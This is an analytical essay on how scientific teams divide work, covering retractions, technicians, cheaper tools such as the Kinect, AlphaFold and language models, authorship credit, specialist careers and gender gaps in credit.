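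Lee and Walsh think handoffs cause some of the errors. Doubts about the data can get lost when the data change hands, so uncertain results look more reliable than they are. Each person may also assume that someone else has checked the work. People who care only about their own part may do just enough to satisfy their colleagues.

All of this can happen among honest researchers, but a division of labor can also hide dishonesty. Lee and Walsh cite the case of James Hunton, an accounting professor. Investigators found that he was the only source of the data and gave his coauthors only summaries, saying that confidentiality agreements prevented him from naming the firms.

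The Hunton case also shows why the association between single-person tasks and retractions may be only partly causal. Someone who plans to invent data has a reason to keep colleagues away from it, so fraud can lead to single-person tasks as well as result from them. Giving honest teams more single-person tasks might therefore raise their retraction rate by less than the comparison implies.

Retracted articles have stayed below 1% of the biomedical literature, according to The Scientist, although their share has risen since 2005. Even if a strict division of labor doubled the risk of retraction, about 98% or more of papers would not be retracted. Undetected mistakes may do more harm, but a study of retractions can't count them.

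To reduce errors, Lee and Walsh recommend independent checks, rotating people between tasks, training them in each other's work, and having people on either side of a handoff share some tasks. They concede that this could make teams less productive. How much less would depend on the project. In a basic laboratory, a lab head who helps analyze the data may improve both output and reliability, if the Japanese estimates are causal. In an applied laboratory, having two members check each other's analysis might reduce productivity less than having the professor do it.

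### What observers see at the bench

The Japanese laboratories averaged about one technician each, but the questions about who did which task did not cover technicians. Shibayama and colleagues assumed that technicians mattered little to the division of tasks because they usually work only on execution.

Stephen Barley studied technical work in many settings, and his *What Do Technicians Do?* (1993) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It describes technicians as working where a larger process meets the physical materials it depends on. They look after these materials and turn them into something other people can use. In some occupations, they also spare colleagues direct contact with the things being studied. For example, a scientist who receives a clean table of cell counts may never learn which cultures nearly died.

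Barley and Bechky (1994) observed technicians at work in laboratories for *In the Backrooms of Science* and found that much of the technicians' skill lay in recognizing and fixing trouble with specimens and instruments. A survey entry such as "experiments: technician, supporting role" does not record this skill, and a plan that treats the technician's work as a simple input to someone else's analysis does not account for it.

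Lee and colleagues cite a 2008 study by W. Hong that found conflict at the same boundary in a geophysics laboratory, between the people who analyzed samples and those who interpreted the results. The first group had deep practical knowledge of the equipment, while the second knew the theoretical literature better. On a questionnaire, this would look like an ordinary division between technical and conceptual work.

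Woo and Walsh (2025) observed materials science laboratories to study what researchers do when they can't get usable experimental data. Such failures often happen before researchers can ask whether a theory is right. They are also one reason technical work can be hard to specify in advance, since written instructions may not cover what to do when a sample cracks.

Observers can also see checking that never appears in a contribution statement. *Managing Laboratory Work through Skepticism* (Owen-Smith, 2001) examines how laboratory members use doubts about each other's work to evaluate and control it. A student may run an assay alone but still have to defend the results to colleagues every week. The measure used in the retraction study counts that assay as a single-person task whether or not colleagues questioned the results.

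## What happens when research tools become cheaper

The Japanese lab heads chose whether to work at the bench, so differences in output could come from their talents rather than from that choice. Studying a sudden fall in the price of a research tool avoids part of this problem. If the price falls for reasons unrelated to how teams organize themselves, well-run and badly run teams have the same reason to change at the same time.

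Economists often compare teams that such a change affects with similar teams that it doesn't, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

Here $A$ is the average among affected teams and $B$ the average in the comparison group. Suppose that 60% of teams in one field include an instrument specialist before a price drop and 45% do afterward. In a neighboring field, where prices stay the same, the share falls from 50% to 48%. The estimated effect is −15 − (−2), or −13 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the share in the first field would also have fallen by 2 points if prices had not changed. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the shares in the two fields changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

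### The Kinect

In 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a cheap motion sensor for its Xbox 360 game console. The electronics company Adafruit offered $2,000 to the first person to make it work with a computer using open-source software, and soon had a winner, according to Digital Trends' *Has the Kinect already been hacked?* People quickly found other uses for it. A group at MIT used it to browse the web, according to Scientific American, and Patrick Bouffard installed one on a drone to detect and avoid obstacles.

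*Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2017) uses the hacking of Microsoft's Kinect to study how a sudden drop in the cost of motion sensing changed research teams. Microsoft had built the Kinect for games, so the timing of the drop had little to do with researchers' plans. After the hack, teams relied less on motion-sensing specialists, and specialists from other areas became more involved by working with people who had broad knowledge. Teodoridis calls these people generalists, meaning that they know many areas, not that they perform many of a paper's tasks.

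The device may have replaced much of the specialist's work, which would explain the result. A team that once needed someone to build a motion-sensing system could now buy the system. A rehabilitation researcher, for example, might need only a colleague who knew enough about both computing and medicine to see what the sensor could do for patients.

The hack therefore changed which fields team members came from. It didn't necessarily reduce the number of tasks each member performed, since the rehabilitation researcher and the colleague could still design the study, collect the data and write the paper together.

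The average can also change without any team replacing its specialist. Suppose 60 of 100 teams have a specialist before the price drop, and all 60 keep theirs. If the cheap sensor attracts 50 new teams and only 10 of them have a specialist, the share falls from 60% to 47%. For a funder who wants more people to enter a field, new teams count as much as old ones. But a lab head who already employs a specialist can't infer from the average that the specialist is no longer useful.

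In *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* (2021), Teodoridis advises companies that want to use new technologies such as AI to mix generalists with specialists, because mixed teams are more likely to innovate. This claim is stronger than the finding about who joined teams, since a tool can make a certain kind of team more common without making it better than the alternatives.

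### Why language models might narrow roles

The Kinect reduced the cost of one kind of technical work, while large language models help with many tasks, from reading papers to writing code. Bianchini and Coroama argue that this broad help will lead people to do fewer tasks on each paper.

One reason is that each task may need fewer people. A team might involve two people in an analysis because one knows the subject and the other knows the statistics. If a language model supplies some of the statistics, the second person adds less. Bianchini and Coroama express the choice of how many people to involve in task $k$ as

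$$n_k^* = \arg\max_{n_k}\,\{f(n_k, C) - \Gamma_k(n_k, C)\}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of people on the task, $C$ is the capability that a language model adds, $f$ is the value of the output and $\Gamma_k$ is the coordination cost. In words, the team picks the number of people that gives the most value after subtracting the cost of coordinating them.

Suppose a second analyst adds 10 units of value, but meetings and corrections take away 6. With a language model, the analyst adds only 4 units before that loss is subtracted. If the model also reduces the loss to 5, the analyst is no longer worth including, but if it reduces the loss to 3, the analyst is still worth including. The prediction therefore holds only if language models reduce the value of a colleague's help by more than they reduce the trouble of working together.

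Cheaper research tools may also increase specialization by making handoffs easier. An analyst may join the writing only to explain why the team chose a certain variable. If a language model can document the code and explain the choice, the writer needs less help and the analyst can stop at the analysis. People would then do fewer kinds of work, even though the tools would let them do more.

Broader abilities could also reduce the division of labor. Someone who can now write usable code may keep the whole analysis instead of passing it to a programmer.

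Bianchini and Coroama also expected teams with a shared history to change less. Such teams already have habits about who does what, and changing them means renegotiating responsibilities and perhaps authorship. A new team has to divide the work from scratch anyway.

### Changes in PLOS ONE papers after ChatGPT

Bianchini and Coroama tested these predictions on 117,211 papers that PLOS ONE published from 2018 to 2025, with 2 to 100 authors each. They used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the turning point. For each year, they estimated how it differed from 2022 after adjusting for field, team size, number of countries, and team members' publication records and career length.

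From 2022 to 2025, the share of authors credited for ideation fell by 2.6 percentage points, or about one fewer person in every four papers for teams of ten. The share fell by 2.7 points for writing, 1.4 for coordination and 0.9 for execution. Participation in data and coding had been rising before 2022, then dipped and returned to about its 2022 level.

Authors also performed an average of 0.08 fewer of the six task groups, and average task overlap fell by 1.8 percentage points, from about 50%. These changes are small. A drop of 0.08 out of six is about 1.3 percentage points, far less than the 37-point gap between small and large teams under the older PLOS list.

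Bianchini and Coroama found the changes only in newly formed teams, meaning those whose exact set of members had not published together before. In these teams, participation by 2025 was 3.0 points lower for writing and 2.7 points lower for ideation than in 2022. Established teams did not depart significantly from their earlier trends.

Established teams wrote only about 15,000 of the papers, so a real change among them would have been harder to detect. But a direct comparison also indicates that new and established teams changed differently. After 2022, participation in ideation fell 2.1 points more in new teams than in established ones, and participation in writing fell 1.4 points more.

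The difference helps rule out some other explanations. If PLOS had changed its submission form, for example, both types of team should have reported different contributions. But established teams also had access to language models, so they are not an untreated group. They may also copy the contribution statement from their previous paper, which would make their division of labor look more stable than it is.

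The definition of an established team is also narrow. Three people who had published together only with a fourth colleague count as a new team. When Bianchini and Coroama sorted new teams by the share of members with earlier ties, participation in writing and task overlap fell below their earlier trends in all three groups, including the one with a share of 50% to 75%. If habits kept teams from changing, the change should shrink steadily as shared history increases, but the results showed no such pattern.

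### How much depends on the comparison

Every team in the study could use ChatGPT after November 2022, so the study has no group like $B$ in the formula above. Bianchini and Coroama instead fitted a straight line to the data from 2018 to 2021, extended it to 2025, and tested whether the later results departed from it. Participation fell significantly below this line in five of the six task groups.

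A test that compares later results with an extended earlier trend can show a shortfall even when the share being measured has not fallen. If the share of authors who write rose by one percentage point a year from 2018 to 2021, the trend line would rise another four points by 2025, and a share that stayed at its 2021 level would count as four points too low. Two of the four years used to draw each line were also pandemic years, when collaboration may have been unusual.

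To avoid those years, Bianchini and Coroama also compared 2018–19 with 2024–25. The table shows the share of authors credited for each task group and the change in percentage points.

| Task group | Raw share, 2018–19 | Raw share, 2024–25 | Adjusted change between those periods | Adjusted change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 66.5% | 65.1% | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| Data and coding | 39.9% | 42.6% | +1.8 | Little change |
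| Execution | 67.7% | 65.7% | −2.2 | −0.9 |
| Writing | 77.8% | 79.2% | +0.8 | −2.7 |
| Coordination | 39.4% | 39.2% | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Funding and resources | 30.9% | 29.3% | −1.4 | Little change |

Whether participation in writing fell depends on the starting year. It rose until 2022 and then declined, so it is lower than in 2022 but slightly higher than in 2018–19. The drop in ideation is more convincing because it appears in both comparisons and came after a period of little change.

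The average number of task groups per author barely changed, from 3.22 in 2018–19 to 3.21 in 2024–25. After adjustment, authors in the later period performed about 0.04 fewer task groups. This decline may not show in the raw average because teams shrank from 6.6 members to 6.2, and people in smaller teams usually perform a larger share of the tasks.

Smaller teams are hard to explain if handoffs have become easier, because in Becker and Murphy's theory, lower coordination costs should make teams larger as well as more specialized. Language models may have reduced the need for colleagues more than they made working with them easier, or the kinds of teams that publish in PLOS ONE may have changed.

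There is some evidence that the mix of papers changed. Physical sciences, which include engineering and computer science, grew from 16% of the papers in 2018 to 23% in 2025, and the number of engineering papers doubled. Adjusting for field removes the average difference between engineers and doctors, but it doesn't account for a change in which engineers submit to the journal. Bianchini and Coroama say they know of no other development that could explain the size, timing and pattern of their results. But the changes are so small that several minor shifts in authors or journal practice could together explain them.

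The pattern across tasks also only partly fits their explanation. They expected the strongest effects in data analysis, coding and writing, where language models help most, and a more moderate one on ideation. Instead, ideation has the most consistent decline, and participation in data and coding is higher than in 2018–19. The OpenAI usage figures they cite for mid-2026 add to the mismatch. Writing and communication accounted for more than 30% of research requests to ChatGPT, and generating ideas and hypotheses for only 7%.

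The number of requests is only a rough guide to a tool's effect on a team, because a few good suggestions might replace a long meeting. Direct records of AI use would be more informative. Bianchini and Coroama tried two programs that detect AI-written text, but both flagged papers from before the release of language models. They propose adding the extent of AI involvement to each CRediT entry. In their own paper, they rated AI involvement highest for software, data curation and visualization, all of which Coroama performed without Bianchini. Their theory predicts this arrangement, but the paper is a single example from two people who know the theory.

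They had no records of who used a language model, so their estimates cover all authors. In a survey they cite, 80% of researchers relied on general-purpose chatbots. If only those researchers changed their behavior, an overall drop of 2.6 points would mean a drop of about 3.3 points among users.

The results by field don't clearly show where the changes were largest. Bianchini and Coroama tested eight outcomes in each of 21 fields and found 33 significant departures from earlier trends at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce roughly 8 to 15, depending on how the tests overlap, so some are probably real. Medicine had departures in all eight outcomes and economics in six. Computer science had only two, though one might expect computer scientists to be among the first to reorganize around language models. Its sample was larger than economics', so a small sample doesn't easily explain the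 difference.

Credit can also change when the same people still supply a paper's ideas and argument. A colleague who used to correct the English in every draft, and received credit for review and editing, may lose that credit if the first author now uses a language model for the corrections. Conversely, an author who now finishes an analysis in two hours instead of two weeks still gets the same credit.

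### Tasks that open and tasks that close

More people may become able to do a task even as fewer people do it on each paper. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe how AI can change who is able to do a task. AI "opens" a task when it reduces the need for narrow technical skill, so that people with general analytical ability can do it, as in social science data analysis. It "closes" a task when it mainly helps people who already have a rare skill, which raises the standard for everyone else. They think this could happen in theoretical physics, where AI tools might benefit only those who can formulate good hypotheses.

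A contribution statement is a poor test of whether a task has opened to more people. Suppose one member of a six-person team can write analysis code, and language models raise that number to four. The team may still need only one person to write the code, so its contribution statement could look the same as before, even though the team could now replace its programmer more easily.

Whether a task opens or closes also depends on how much the AI can do. A tool that only tests hypotheses gives an advantage to people who have good ones. That advantage shrinks if the tool can also propose good hypotheses or carry out the research itself. The theoretical physics example is therefore a prediction about particular tools, not a permanent feature of the field.

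Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to raise output most when it brings people into tasks that have too few. They measure how evenly skills cover the tasks with a geometric mean, which falls sharply when even one task is short of people. In a simplified version with invented numbers, 16 researchers work on four tasks. If 5, 5, 5 and 1 of them can do each task, the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[4]{5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 1} \approx 3.3$$

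With four people on each of the four tasks, output is 4, about 20% higher than when the same number of researchers leaves one task understaffed. AI that helps people move into the understaffed task would therefore raise output, while AI that draws even more people into the other three would lower it. In materials science, Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to attract people to designing new compounds and leave too few to make and test them in the laboratory.

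### AlphaFold and the work around it

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, made it cheaper to predict the shapes of proteins, but Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that the rate of laboratory measurements of protein structures had stayed almost the same. Researchers seem to use the predictions to help with these measurements rather than replace them.

Hill and Stein also compared proteins without a known structure with those that already had one, because AlphaFold offered more new information about the first group. Basic research on that group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after one because a general increase in research funding, for instance, would tend to affect both groups. It shows that AlphaFold's predictions changed which proteins people studied, but it doesn't show whether they changed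 how people divided the work.

Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* followed academic groups that took part in CASP, a protein structure prediction competition where AlphaFold had unprecedented success in 2018. Lab heads with broad expertise shrank their groups and shifted them toward members who also had broad expertise, while specialized lab heads expanded their groups and hired more computer scientists.

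All these groups faced the same advance at the same time, so it can't explain why they responded differently. The lab head's expertise might, but so might other differences between specialists and generalists, such as funding or commitment to the problem. Either way, the laboratories did not all move toward a single team size once predictions improved.

Accounts differ on whom the specialist laboratories hired. Agrawal and colleagues describe an earlier version of Cavalli's work as showing that these laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret AlphaFold's predictions. Cavalli's own summary mentions computer scientists and is the more reliable source. Hiring biologists would suggest that easier prediction created more checking work, while hiring computer scientists would suggest that laboratories wanted to build on the new methods or compete with them.

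### Larger teams in AI projects

Research proposals seem to show the opposite pattern from the PLOS ONE papers. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined funded and unfunded proposals to a large international funding agency. Projects that used AI had larger teams, spent more of their budgets on people and covered a broader set of tasks. Ideation and experimentation were among the tasks that expanded. The projects' scientific results were only modestly better, and the improvement was concentrated among the most successful projects.

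These associations may not be causal, because an ambitious scientist may both plan a bigger project and include AI in it. Hosseinioun and colleagues measured how many tasks a whole project covered, while Bianchini and Coroama measured how many each author performed. A project can add tasks and people while each person's role becomes narrower.

Whether a team has to add people to use AI also depends on the kind of AI. Hosseinioun and colleagues included various types, while Bianchini and Coroama focused on language models that anyone can use. A hospital team that wants to train its own system to read scans may have to hire a machine learning researcher, but it can use a chatbot to edit its manuscript without adding anyone.

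## How divided work is credited and what it does to careers

As teams grow, their author lists get longer, and it becomes harder to tell what each person did. Funding, tenure and hiring committees often judge each author's contribution by their place in the list, according to *Analysis of justification for author order and gender bias in author order*. Someone with a narrow role can therefore do essential work on many papers and get little credit for it from these committees.

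### What readers get wrong about author order

In 2017, Sauermann and Haeussler compared author order with the contribution statements in about 12,000 articles. The University of Passau's *Whose name comes first* reports that inferring people's contributions from author order is more error-prone for larger teams and for certain types of authors.

The larger share of middle authors on bigger teams could explain part of this increase. Suppose readers guess correctly for 90% of first and last authors but only 60% of middle authors. They would be right about 80% of the people on a three-author paper and 65% of those on a twelve-author paper. *The rise of the middle author* found that larger teams are also more likely to list their middle authors alphabetically, in which case the order of those names doesn't reflect what each person did.

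The first and last positions in an author list can also be misleading. *Author contributions to ecological publications* surveyed lead authors of papers from 83 journals. Lead authors did similar tasks across papers, but the tasks of middle and last authors varied widely. According to Georgia Tech, some teams give the prominent positions to people who did mainly empirical work, and others to people who made conceptual contributions.

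Contribution statements could correct these mistakes, but most of the 6,000 corresponding authors whom Sauermann and Haeussler surveyed did not find them more useful than author order. Respondents used the statements to learn what skills a person had brought to a project, but still relied on author order to judge who did the most work and deserved the most credit. This is sensible, because a statement may list four people under data analysis without indicating that one of them did nearly all of it.

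Respondents disagreed strongly about whether journals should ask for more detail. Some welcomed the idea, and others feared it would damage teamwork. Both could be right, since stating each person's share of the analysis would help a hiring committee but would also give team members another reason to argue.

Even when a note says that two authors contributed equally, the person listed second still gets less credit, partly because reference lists and automated research profiles often leave out the note.

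### Rules that expect authors to do both kinds of work

The medical editors' rule that authors must help with the text as well as the design or the data makes it harder for people who do technical work to qualify as authors. A technician who ran every experiment must also work on the text, while a professor who helped plan the study and revised the draft can qualify without collecting or analyzing any data.

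Many teams seem to ignore the rule. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pools 15 surveys in which 5,111 researchers described what their coauthors had done. By the medical editors' rules, these descriptions implied honorary authorship in 51% of cases, compared with 26% in surveys that simply asked whether a coauthor had done too little. The two sets of surveys had different respondents, but the gap suggests that many researchers accept coauthors whom the rules would exclude.

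Since May 2023, most PLOS journals, though not *PLOS Medicine*, have granted authorship for one kind of substantial contribution, such as collecting data or creating software, as long as the person also approves the paper and takes responsibility for it. A programmer can therefore be an author without editing the manuscript.

The change also makes the evidence on language models harder to interpret. The drop in writing credits that Bianchini and Coroama found after 2022 would also be expected if authors no longer needed such a credit to qualify. The new rule could also have lowered the share of authors credited with ideas, by admitting authors who did only technical work. Established teams publish under the same rule, so it does not easily explain why the declines appeared only in newly formed teams, unless the established teams kept reusing their old statements.

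### More citations, shared among more people

A paper by four scientists may be better than a paper by one, but each of the four has to share the credit and spend time coordinating, which the paper's citation count doesn't show. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bikard, Murray and Gans (2013) adapted Becker and Murphy's model of specialization to the choice of whether to collaborate. In their version, a scientist divides a fixed amount of time among several projects and wants to maximize the citations they personally get credit for.

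Suppose four scientists could each write one paper a year alone, and each paper would get 40 citations. Together they would write only three papers a year, because meetings take time, but each paper would get 48 citations. Their total would fall from 160 citations to 144. Whether each scientist gains from collaborating depends on how much credit people give to each of a paper's authors.

| Credit to each author | Share with four authors | Citations credited to each scientist per year |
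|---|---|---|
| Full credit, $1$ | 100% | 144 |
| $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 50% | 72 |
| Equal split, $1/N$ | 25% | 36 |
| Working alone | 100% of their own paper | 40 |

If credit were split equally, the four scientists would do better working alone. Under the square-root rule, each would get half the credit, or 72 citations' worth, for joining a team that produces less in total than they would separately. Because the four shares add up to 200%, the rule rewards collaboration even when it wastes effort.

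Bikard and colleagues compared these rules with the behavior of 661 faculty members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1976 to 2006. They excluded anyone who had worked on a paper with more than 20 authors, which left 21,054 publications. They compared each scientist's more collaborative years with their own less collaborative years, so that differences in talent or sociability between scientists would not distort the results. They also adjusted for career stage and each department's average in each year.

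In years when a scientist's papers had one more author on average, each paper got about 10% more citations. The scientist's number of papers did not change significantly, but it fell by about 7% when credit for each paper was split equally among its authors. Total credited citations rose if every author got full credit, fell under an equal split, and did not change significantly under the square-root rule.

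Bikard and colleagues infer that the square-root rule best describes how science rewards the MIT scientists, who would have little reason to collaborate so much if credit were split equally. In a later summary, *Scientific Teamwork*, Gans and Murray (2016) report that under an equal split, papers with more than three authors would on average have been a mistake for these scientists, yet the average team in the data had 3.8.

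This inference assumes that scientists choose collaborators to maximize their own credited citations. Professors also take on students because teaching them is part of the job, and a professor with a large laboratory may be unable to do all the experiments alone. Either reason would lead to more collaboration than an equal split of credit justifies, whatever the true rule for credit. A scientist may also invite more people in years when they have a better idea, so some of the extra citations could come from the idea itself.

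The square-root rule also gives every author of a paper the same share of credit. A professor at MIT may get that share for being last on a five-author paper, but a technician listed third probably gets less. The results are therefore better evidence of why lab heads form teams than of what junior members gain from joining them.

Working with someone from another department was associated with a larger gain in citations and a smaller loss of productivity than working with someone in the same department. The trade-off was least favorable with a more senior colleague in the same department, which Bikard and colleagues interpret as a sign that the senior partner was free-riding. They could examine this only for years in which all of a scientist's coauthors were at MIT.

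Gans and Murray's model also suggests that a lab head should wait until the end of a project to decide whether a junior scientist will be an author, when the head can see how much the junior scientist contributed. If heads are known to grant authorship only for significant work, readers can infer that a junior scientist named on a paper did such work, and junior scientists have a strong reason to do it. But this works only if lab heads keep their word. A student whose experiment fails through bad luck could also work as hard as anyone else and not be made an author.

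### Leaders, specialists and supporting scientists

To learn how narrow roles affect careers, researchers need to know people's tasks over decades, but contribution statements became common only recently. Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020), in *Task specialization across research careers*, therefore predicted the tasks that had not been recorded. They used contribution statements from 70,694 medical and life science papers in PLOS journals, covering 347,136 authors, to train a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. The model predicted who did each of the five PLOS tasks.

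The model used four inputs about the paper (its type and its numbers of authors, institutions and countries) and three about the author (position in the author list, years since first publication and average number of papers per year). It was wrong about 6% to 8% of the time for each task on PLOS papers that Robinson-Garcia and colleagues had held back from training.

They then applied the model to 6,236,239 papers by 222,925 of the authors, including papers published long before contribution statements existed. Each of these authors had at least five papers and had first published in 1980 or later. For each author at each career stage, they took the median predicted probability of doing each task.

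Next they looked for archetypes, the extreme profiles that can be mixed in different proportions to approximate everyone else's. They found three and assigned each person to the closest one.

- Leaders were likely to do every task except running experiments, and especially likely to design studies and write.
- Specialized scientists were most likely to run experiments and analyze data.
- Supporting scientists had fairly low probabilities for all five tasks.

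These types are broader than the specialists and generalists in studies of single papers. A "specialized" scientist here could still do several tasks, and even junior scientists of both types averaged more than two contributions per paper.

There was no leader type among junior scientists (less than five years past their first publication) and no specialized type among late-career scientists (30 years or more past it). The table shows the percentage of each type who reached the next career stage.

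| From | To | Leader | Specialized | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (under 5 years) | Early career | – | 93% | 83% |
| Early career (5 to 14 years) | Mid-career | 84% | 30% | 16% |
| Mid-career (15 to 29 years) | Late career | 37% | 1% | 2% |

A scientist who still does mainly technical work after five years appears to have much worse career prospects than one who has moved into design and writing. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues conclude that science needs people in specialized and supporting roles but gives them little chance to advance, and they call for a reward system with more than one model of success.

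Starting out in technical work did not visibly harm scientists' careers. Of those who reached late career, 98% had been specialized as juniors, but a high share was to be expected because about 85% of all juniors were specialized. Two-thirds of late-career scientists were of the supporting type, perhaps because they had handed the leading role to younger colleagues.

### How much of the survival gap is built in

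The percentages depend on how the model made its predictions, because it had no data on what most of these people did on most of their papers. One of its inputs was years since first publication. If two scientists have identical careers for seven years and then one leaves, the early-career profile of the one who left covers only years 5 to 7, while the other's covers years 5 to 14. Because the model associates experience with more writing and fewer experiments, the scientist who stayed will tend to look more like a leader, even if their tasks never changed.

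Author position creates a similar problem. A scientist who is often last author probably already heads a laboratory and may have a permanent job. The job could explain both the leader profile and the long career. Publication rate, another input, could affect survival directly, since committees count papers when they decide whom to keep.

The way people entered the sample may matter even more. Everyone had a PLOS paper from 2006 to 2013, and the publication records ended in 2017. Someone who first published in 1990 was already in mid-career when they entered the sample, while someone who first published in 2005 could not reach mid-career before the records ended. Only people who first published between 1992 and 2002 could have either reached mid-career or failed to. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues recognize that their sample mixes generations, but people who had not yet had time to advance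 appear to be included in the percentages as if they had failed to.

This would create a gap if older generations more often looked like leaders in their early careers, which is likely. Teams used to be smaller, and people in small teams perform more tasks each. Suppose that 70% of those who started between 1992 and 2002 reached mid-career regardless of their role, and that 100 leaders and 100 specialized scientists started in these years:

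| | Before 1992 (all reach mid-career) | 1992–2002 (70% do) | After 2002 (none can) | Total who reach mid-career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 leaders | 50 | 40 | 10 | 78 |
| 100 specialized scientists | 10 | 30 | 60 | 31 |

These invented numbers come close to the published 84% and 30%, even though role has no effect on survival in the example. The real generations may have been less lopsided, in which case some of the gap would remain, but the published figures can't show how much.

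The late-career percentages suffer more severely from the same weakness, because only people who first published by 1987 could have reached that stage. A fairer test would follow people who started in the same year and compare them by the tasks their papers actually reported. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to think that narrow technical roles make an academic career harder, but not that they cut a person's chance of lasting 15 years from 84% to 30%.

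### Scientists who never lead a paper

Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018), in *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, checked whether scientists had ever led a publication, a simpler measure that doesn't rely on predicted roles. They grouped 71,164 scientists in astronomy, 20,704 in ecology and 17,646 in robotics by when they began publishing.

About 25% of scientists who entered their field in the 1960s spent their whole publishing career as supporting authors, compared with 60% of those who entered in the 2010s. The time it took for half of a cohort to stop publishing fell from 35 years to five over the same period.

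Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams* describes many supporting authors as specialists in techniques such as statistics, electron microscopy and mass spectrometry, who often move between temporary posts. Scientists who had led papers tended to have longer careers if they published more in their first five years. For supporting scientists, none of the researchers' measures predicted who would stay. Even among lead authors, early productivity did not reliably predict any one person's career.

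Larger teams would produce more people who never lead a paper, even without a new class of specialists. Each paper has one lead author, so half of the author positions on two-author papers are lead positions, but only a fifth are on five-author papers. Some of the 60% who never led a paper are students who helped with one or two and then left, and others may be technicians whom a 1960s laboratory would have thanked in the acknowledgments. People who entered the field in the 2010s had also had little time to lead a paper when the study came out in 2018. The 60% is therefore not a measure of how many scientists make a career of technical support.

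Milojević and colleagues could not tell where people went after they stopped publishing. Walsh mentions teaching, research administration and industrial research as possible destinations. A writer on an American Geophysical Union blog (AGU, 2018) objected to calling these people a "temporary workforce" and to treating departure from academic research as a failure to survive. The objection is fair, because these data don't distinguish a person who left for a better job in industry from one who couldn't get a contract renewed.

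*Demographic dynamics of the Japanese astronomy and astrophysics publication community during 1996-2025* (2026) cites a survey of people in Japan with doctorates in the field. Nearly 80% had gone straight into a fixed-term post, and 35% had never held a permanent one. Those who graduated after 2000 took substantially longer to get permanent jobs than earlier graduates. This supports the idea that insecure work has become more common, but the survey covered everyone with a doctorate in the field, so it doesn't show that people in technical roles fared worse.

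### Gender and the allocation of tasks

If technical work brings less credit, it matters who gets assigned to it. Macaluso and colleagues (2016) found that women were more likely to have performed experiments and men to have done the other tasks, even among people with careers of similar length. This finding is the most direct evidence of a gendered split in tasks, because it comes from reported contributions.

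Robinson-Garcia and colleagues found a similar pattern in their predicted roles. In early career, 43% of men and 27% of women were leaders, rising to 77% and 65% in mid-career. Their model did not use gender as an input when predicting tasks, so the gap must come from differences in inputs such as author position and publication rate. The model would miss any tendency for women to run more of the experiments than men in the same author position. Women in the sample may also have started their careers more recently on average, and later starters were more likely to work in large teams.

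Not every study finds this split. *Gender inequities in patterns of authorship contributions in dentistry* reports no significant difference between men and women in any of five types of contribution, although female first authors reported collecting data more often. The estimates were uncertain by several percentage points in each direction, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

Women may get authorship less often than men for the same kind of work. *Dissecting the gender divide* compares 122,072 authors of PLOS papers with 63,343 people named only in the acknowledgments. Among people who contributed to investigation and analysis, about 70% of the men and 65% of the women were authors. The gap was smaller, at 88% and 86%, in pairs of one man and one woman who had worked together. There was no significant difference for supplying materials.

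Part of this gap could reflect differences in how much people contributed. A computer program sorted the acknowledgments by keyword and classified both "help" and "assistance" as investigation and analysis. A woman thanked for an afternoon's help would therefore be in the same category as a man who spent a year on the experiments. If women more often gave small amounts of help, the comparison would show a gap even if teams applied the same standard to everyone.

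Authorship depended on status as well as gender. Highly cited people were more likely to be authors than less cited people in the same role, and a highly cited woman was more likely to be an author than a less cited man she worked with. This doesn't rule out gender bias, since earlier unequal treatment could be one reason more of the highly cited scientists were men.

*Women are credited less in science than men* also examines how much people did to earn authorship. In a survey of 2,297 authors, women reported an average of 6.34 types of contribution to a recent paper and men reported 6.11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The differences were clearer for two tasks. About 44% of women and 37% of men had curated data, while 52% of women and 46% of men had written the original draft. The drafting result conflicts with a simple division of labor in which women do the technical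 work and men do the writing. It is consistent with the idea that women need to contribute more to become authors, though women may also report their contributions more fully.

### Permanent specialists or broadly trained scientists

Universities could respond to short technical careers by creating more permanent posts for specialists. Walsh argues that supporting scientists are now a lasting part of research, but that hiring, promotion and pay still follow a model with only professors and students. *The Growing Importance of a Tech Savvy Astronomy and Astrophysics Workforce* (2019) makes the same case for people who support astronomers' work with data, many of whom have doctorates in astronomy or physics. The white paper calls for separate training and promotion tracks to keep them in the field, though it acknowledges that astronomers have not tracked how many people do this work.

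The economic case for specialists is that they reduce the total time spent on training. Suppose a technique takes six months to master, and six students in a laboratory each need it for one month a year over four years. If every student learns it, they spend 36 months training to do 24 months of work. One specialist could train for six months, do the same 24 months of work, and have 18 months of the four years left for other laboratories. The specialist would also remain after the students graduated. The saving would shrink if the specialist had to spend many hours learning what each student needed.

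However, those 36 months are partly education. Students who have never used the technique may not recognize a bad result from a specialist. They may also propose experiments that can't work, like the Japanese lab heads who, according to one interviewee, lost touch with bench work. Broad training would also make it easier to rotate people between tasks, which Lee and Walsh recommend for catching errors.

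Permanent posts also commit money to a skill that may lose its value. A laboratory that gave a motion-sensing expert a lifetime job in 2009 would have regretted it after the Kinect came out, unless the expert could move on to something else. Broad training protects both the laboratory and the scientist against such changes. It also lets scientists find out whether they are good at conceptual work before they settle into a technical role.

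A permanent post makes most sense for a skill that is slow to learn, changes gradually and serves several laboratories, such as running an electron microscope. Broad training makes more sense for data analysis, which almost every scientist needs in order to judge results. A laboratory can also combine the two, because students may be able to learn to spot a bad micrograph in weeks even if taking a good one requires months of practice. No one has randomly assigned laboratories to the two approaches, so predictions of how much either would raise output rest mostly on theory.

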